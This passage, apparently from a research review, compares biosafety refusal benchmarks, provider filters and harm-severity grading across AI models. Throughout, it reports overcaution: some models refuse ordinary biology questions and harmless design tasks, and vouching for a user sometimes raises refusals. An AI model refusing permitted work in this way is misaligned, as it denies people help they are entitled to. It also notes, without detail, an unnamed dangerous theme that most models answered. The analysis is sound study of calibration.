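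Gemini's row shows that it responded to stated purpose far more than to the target, but its partial answers complicate the comparison. At the dual-use tier, Gemini and Grok each gave full help 16.2% of the time. Grok refused nearly all the other requests, while Gemini mostly gave partial answers. If those answers left out the dangerous parts, Gemini handled the tier about as safely as Grok and more helpfully, but Weidener and colleagues did not assess how much a partial answer would help a wrongdoer.

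GPT-5.4 Mini refused dual-use research more often than openly harmful requests, which looks like the opposite of calibration. Scoring differences explain some of this. Judge models scored the research answers and counted deflections as refusals, but the researchers searched the openly harmful set for refusal phrases, which can miss indirect refusals. Deflections made up 14.9 of the 42.1 points, so they can't account for the whole gap.

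A deeper limitation of the benchmark is that refusing its dual-use prompts isn't always right. For example, a protein that binds tightly to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. The tiers come from biosafety categories and official lists of dangerous agents, which give some indication of the harm an organism could do (*h*) but little of how much a given design task would help someone do it (*u*). Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to judge whether each refusal was warranted. A high J means that a model distinguishes the tiers, but the model could still be refusing the wrong prompts.

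### Whether the refusals came from reasoning

Weidener and colleagues argue that Claude's refusals reflect how Anthropic serves the models more than the models' own judgement. Of the four Claude models' 2,223 refusals, 2,218 (99.8%) received the same reason code, the one for citing a safety policy. The researchers infer that Anthropic relies on a few standard refusal templates instead of case-by-case reasoning.

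The reason codes are weak evidence for this, because the researchers' rules produced much of the uniformity. When a service reported that it had filtered a reply, the researchers recorded a safety-policy refusal without sending the reply to the judge models. All of Claude's refusals of the openly harmful requests were filter notices, and so were the overwhelming majority in a follow-up test. If the same is true of the main test, the 99.8% mostly reflects how the researchers coded these notices and isn't evidence of how Claude words a refusal.

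The filter notices are better evidence for the same conclusion, because the model's chain of thought can't explain a refusal if a filter outside the model blocked the reply. Still, the blocks depended on the details of the request. On harmless prompts, the Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. On borderline prompts, they refused 35.0% of requests for data-processing scripts and 100% of all other requests. Some part of Anthropic's system treated tasks differently, roughly according to how directly someone could use the output.

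In the follow-up, Weidener and colleagues gave five models four alternative system prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four, including one that said the user was a credentialed researcher. Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing none to refusing 86.7% when told to refuse if in doubt. The Claude models' consistent refusal across system prompts is consistent with a filter that responds mainly to subject matter.

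Vouching for the user seemed to make Sonnet 4.6 refuse harmless prompts more often, with refusals rising from 41.7% to 61.7%. Campbell and colleagues similarly found that claims of authorisation were associated with more refusals in cybersecurity. The Sonnet 4.6 result could be due to chance, since it comes from only 12 prompts and the confidence intervals overlap.

### Three sets of biological questions

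Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, covered a wider range of biology. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts in three sets:

- 249 on narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as evading the screening of DNA orders, which models should refuse to discuss with general users.
- 149 on dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses, which models should reserve for verified scientists.
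- 144 on ordinary biology, including basic questions about risky subjects, which models should always answer.

Each of the 52 models answered every prompt ten times at the highest reasoning setting available to the public. Three judge models assessed whether each answer contained the content the user had asked for. Answers that included this content with warnings still counted as compliance, while those that gave only general or related information counted as refusals.

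Refusal rates on the two restricted sets combined ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the ordinary questions. The Claude models that refused dangerous prompts most often also refused ordinary questions most often. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the ordinary questions and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Both models' needless refusals were concentrated in questions close to the boundary.

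BioTIER's headline score pools the catastrophic and dual-use sets, so it can't show whether models are stricter about the catastrophic one. Only ten of the 398 restricted prompts were reliably refused by every model. Nine of those were in the catastrophic set, which hints that models are stricter about it. However, that set makes up 63% of the restricted prompts, so a random draw of ten would contain nine or more from it about 6% of the time. The worst gap in refusals was also in the catastrophic set, where most models answered every prompt on one theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons. Even for the four models that refused most, this theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts they wrongly answered.

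The models largely agreed on which prompts to refuse. A stricter model usually refused nearly everything that a more lenient one refused, plus other prompts. Models would produce this pattern if they ranked biological requests in a similar order and differed mainly in where they set the threshold. Grok was an exception and refused a noticeably different set of prompts. The unnamed theme shows that a shared order can still be wrong.

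OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison between policy-trained reasoning models and older chat models. GPT-4-generation models refused about 11% to 26% of the restricted prompts, while o3 refused 73.1% and GPT-5 refused 73.4%. o3 also refused slightly more of the ordinary questions than most models. The older and newer models differ in much more than reasoning, and o3-mini, which had both stages of deliberative alignment, refused fewer than half of the restricted prompts. gpt-oss-120b refused only 47.1%, although it gave almost no harmful help in FlagEval's tests. BioTIER's prompts are harder to recognise as dangerous, and OpenAI's policies may allow some of what BioTIER's experts would restrict.

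### Why the biology results disagree

Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything in RefusalBench but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's restricted prompts. The difference is far too large to come from the choice of questions alone. In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues counted filtered replies as refusals, so a filter on the service they used to access the model might explain the difference. Neither group tested this, so RefusalBench's result is poor evidence that Kimi itself refuses so often.

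Claude Opus 4.7 also scores very differently on the two benchmarks. Its J is 0.742 on BioTIER, calculated from the published rates, and 0.234 on RefusalBench. In this case, the questions probably do contribute to the gap. RefusalBench's harmless prompts are all practical design tasks that match the dangerous ones in form. BioTIER's harmless prompts are shorter and more conceptual than its dangerous ones, so a model can separate them partly by style. RefusalBench is therefore the harder and more informative test of whether a model responds to severity, though a narrow one.

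Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first run in May. Each model's score on the ordinary questions changed by at most about two points, but three of the models changed considerably on the restricted questions.

| Restricted prompts refused (%) | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5 | 73.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2 | 68.0 |
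| GPT-5.5 | 67.2 | 52.3 |

Google's developer API produced none of Gemini's refusals in May and almost all of them in July. Google had evidently added or changed a filter. The filter blocked many more dangerous requests while adding almost no needless refusals, which is what developers hope reasoning will do. A refusal rate measured through a public service can therefore change by 28 points without any change in how the model reasons.

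### How the severity of answers compares with the severity of prompts

Hu and colleagues had people grade prompts and answers on the same four-point scale, from safe to high severity, instead of counting refusals. They collected 1,250 pairs, using answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off. This removes the problem that complicates the biology results.

The overall split (61% of answers less harmful than the prompt, 36% equally harmful and 3% more harmful) understates how often the models reduced harm, because 396 of the prompts were safe to begin with and couldn't become safer. The published counts allow a clearer breakdown:

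| | Prompts | Answer less harmful | Equally harmful | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts | 396 | – | 364 | 32 |
| Harmful prompts | 854 | 763 | 83 | 8 |

Most of the "equally harmful" answers were safe answers to safe prompts. When the prompt was harmful, the answer was less harmful 89% of the time.

The models also rarely reduced the harm without eliminating it. Of the 763 answers that reduced the harm, 745 were completely safe and only 18 kept some lower level of harm. This gives little sign that the models allow a small amount of risk to be helpful, as OpenAI's reward permits. That isn't necessarily bad, since a good safe-completion can be both useful and entirely safe.

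Some evidence suggests that the models were more cautious with the most severe prompts. Only seven answers in the study reached high severity, so at most seven of the 344 high-severity prompts (2%) got an equally severe answer. That leaves at least 76 equally severe answers among the 510 low- and medium-severity prompts (15%). Part of this difference comes from the scale itself, because there are more severity levels below a high-severity prompt for an answer to fall into.

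The larger problem is that the scale measures how explicit a text is, not how much damage it could do. When a user remarked that the thumbscrew was an early modern instrument of torture, the model described how it crushed the fingers, and the violence grade rose from safe to medium. Advice on using restraints without injury got the highest grade for sexual content. Both answers have a *u* of about zero in the decision rule, because they give a wrongdoer no real help. Some of the 40 answers graded more severe than their prompts were therefore good answers.

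After adjusting for the severity of the prompts, Hu and colleagues found harmful content in 11.8% of GPT-4's answers and 11.2% of GPT-5.1's, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5.1 can reason, while GPT-4 has no separate chain of thought. However, the comparison gives limited evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the two models received different prompts and Hu and colleagues don't state whether GPT-5.1 was reasoning.

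Six other models also received 600 public prompts. gpt-oss-120b reduced the severity of harmful prompts most often (93.3%) and Grok 4 least often (79.3%), although both are reasoning models. GPT-5 graded these answers, but it is unreliable at this. In the main study, when it flagged an answer as harmful in a given category, human graders agreed only 23% of the time.

### Severity and reasoning in the same test

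The benchmarks differ in what they vary and in what they report about reasoning:

| Benchmark | What changes with severity | Reasoning during the test | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRBench | Intent, detail and scope of the harm | On for all models, on and off for Qwen3 | 0 |
| RefusalBench | The target protein | No setting reported | 47 |
| BioTIER | The subject and how dangerous the information is | Highest available setting | 144 |
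| Hu and colleagues | How explicit the prompt is | No setting reported | 396 |

None of these tests compares a policy-trained model with its reasoning on and off at each level of severity. SafeRBench comes closest, but Gao and colleagues ran that comparison only on Qwen3, which they don't describe as trained to reason over written safety policies. BioTIER includes many of OpenAI's policy-trained models but ran each at a single setting. Anthropic's comparison of Claude with thinking on and off averages over all levels of harm.

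The missing experiment could use RefusalBench's matched prompts on a model without outside filters, such as gpt-oss-120b, at low and high reasoning effort. It would need many more prompts, because with 47 in a tier and a refusal rate near 50%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Using the same prompts at both settings would narrow the margin somewhat, but the effect might still be too small to detect, since thinking changed Claude's error rates on plain requests by less than 1.5 points.
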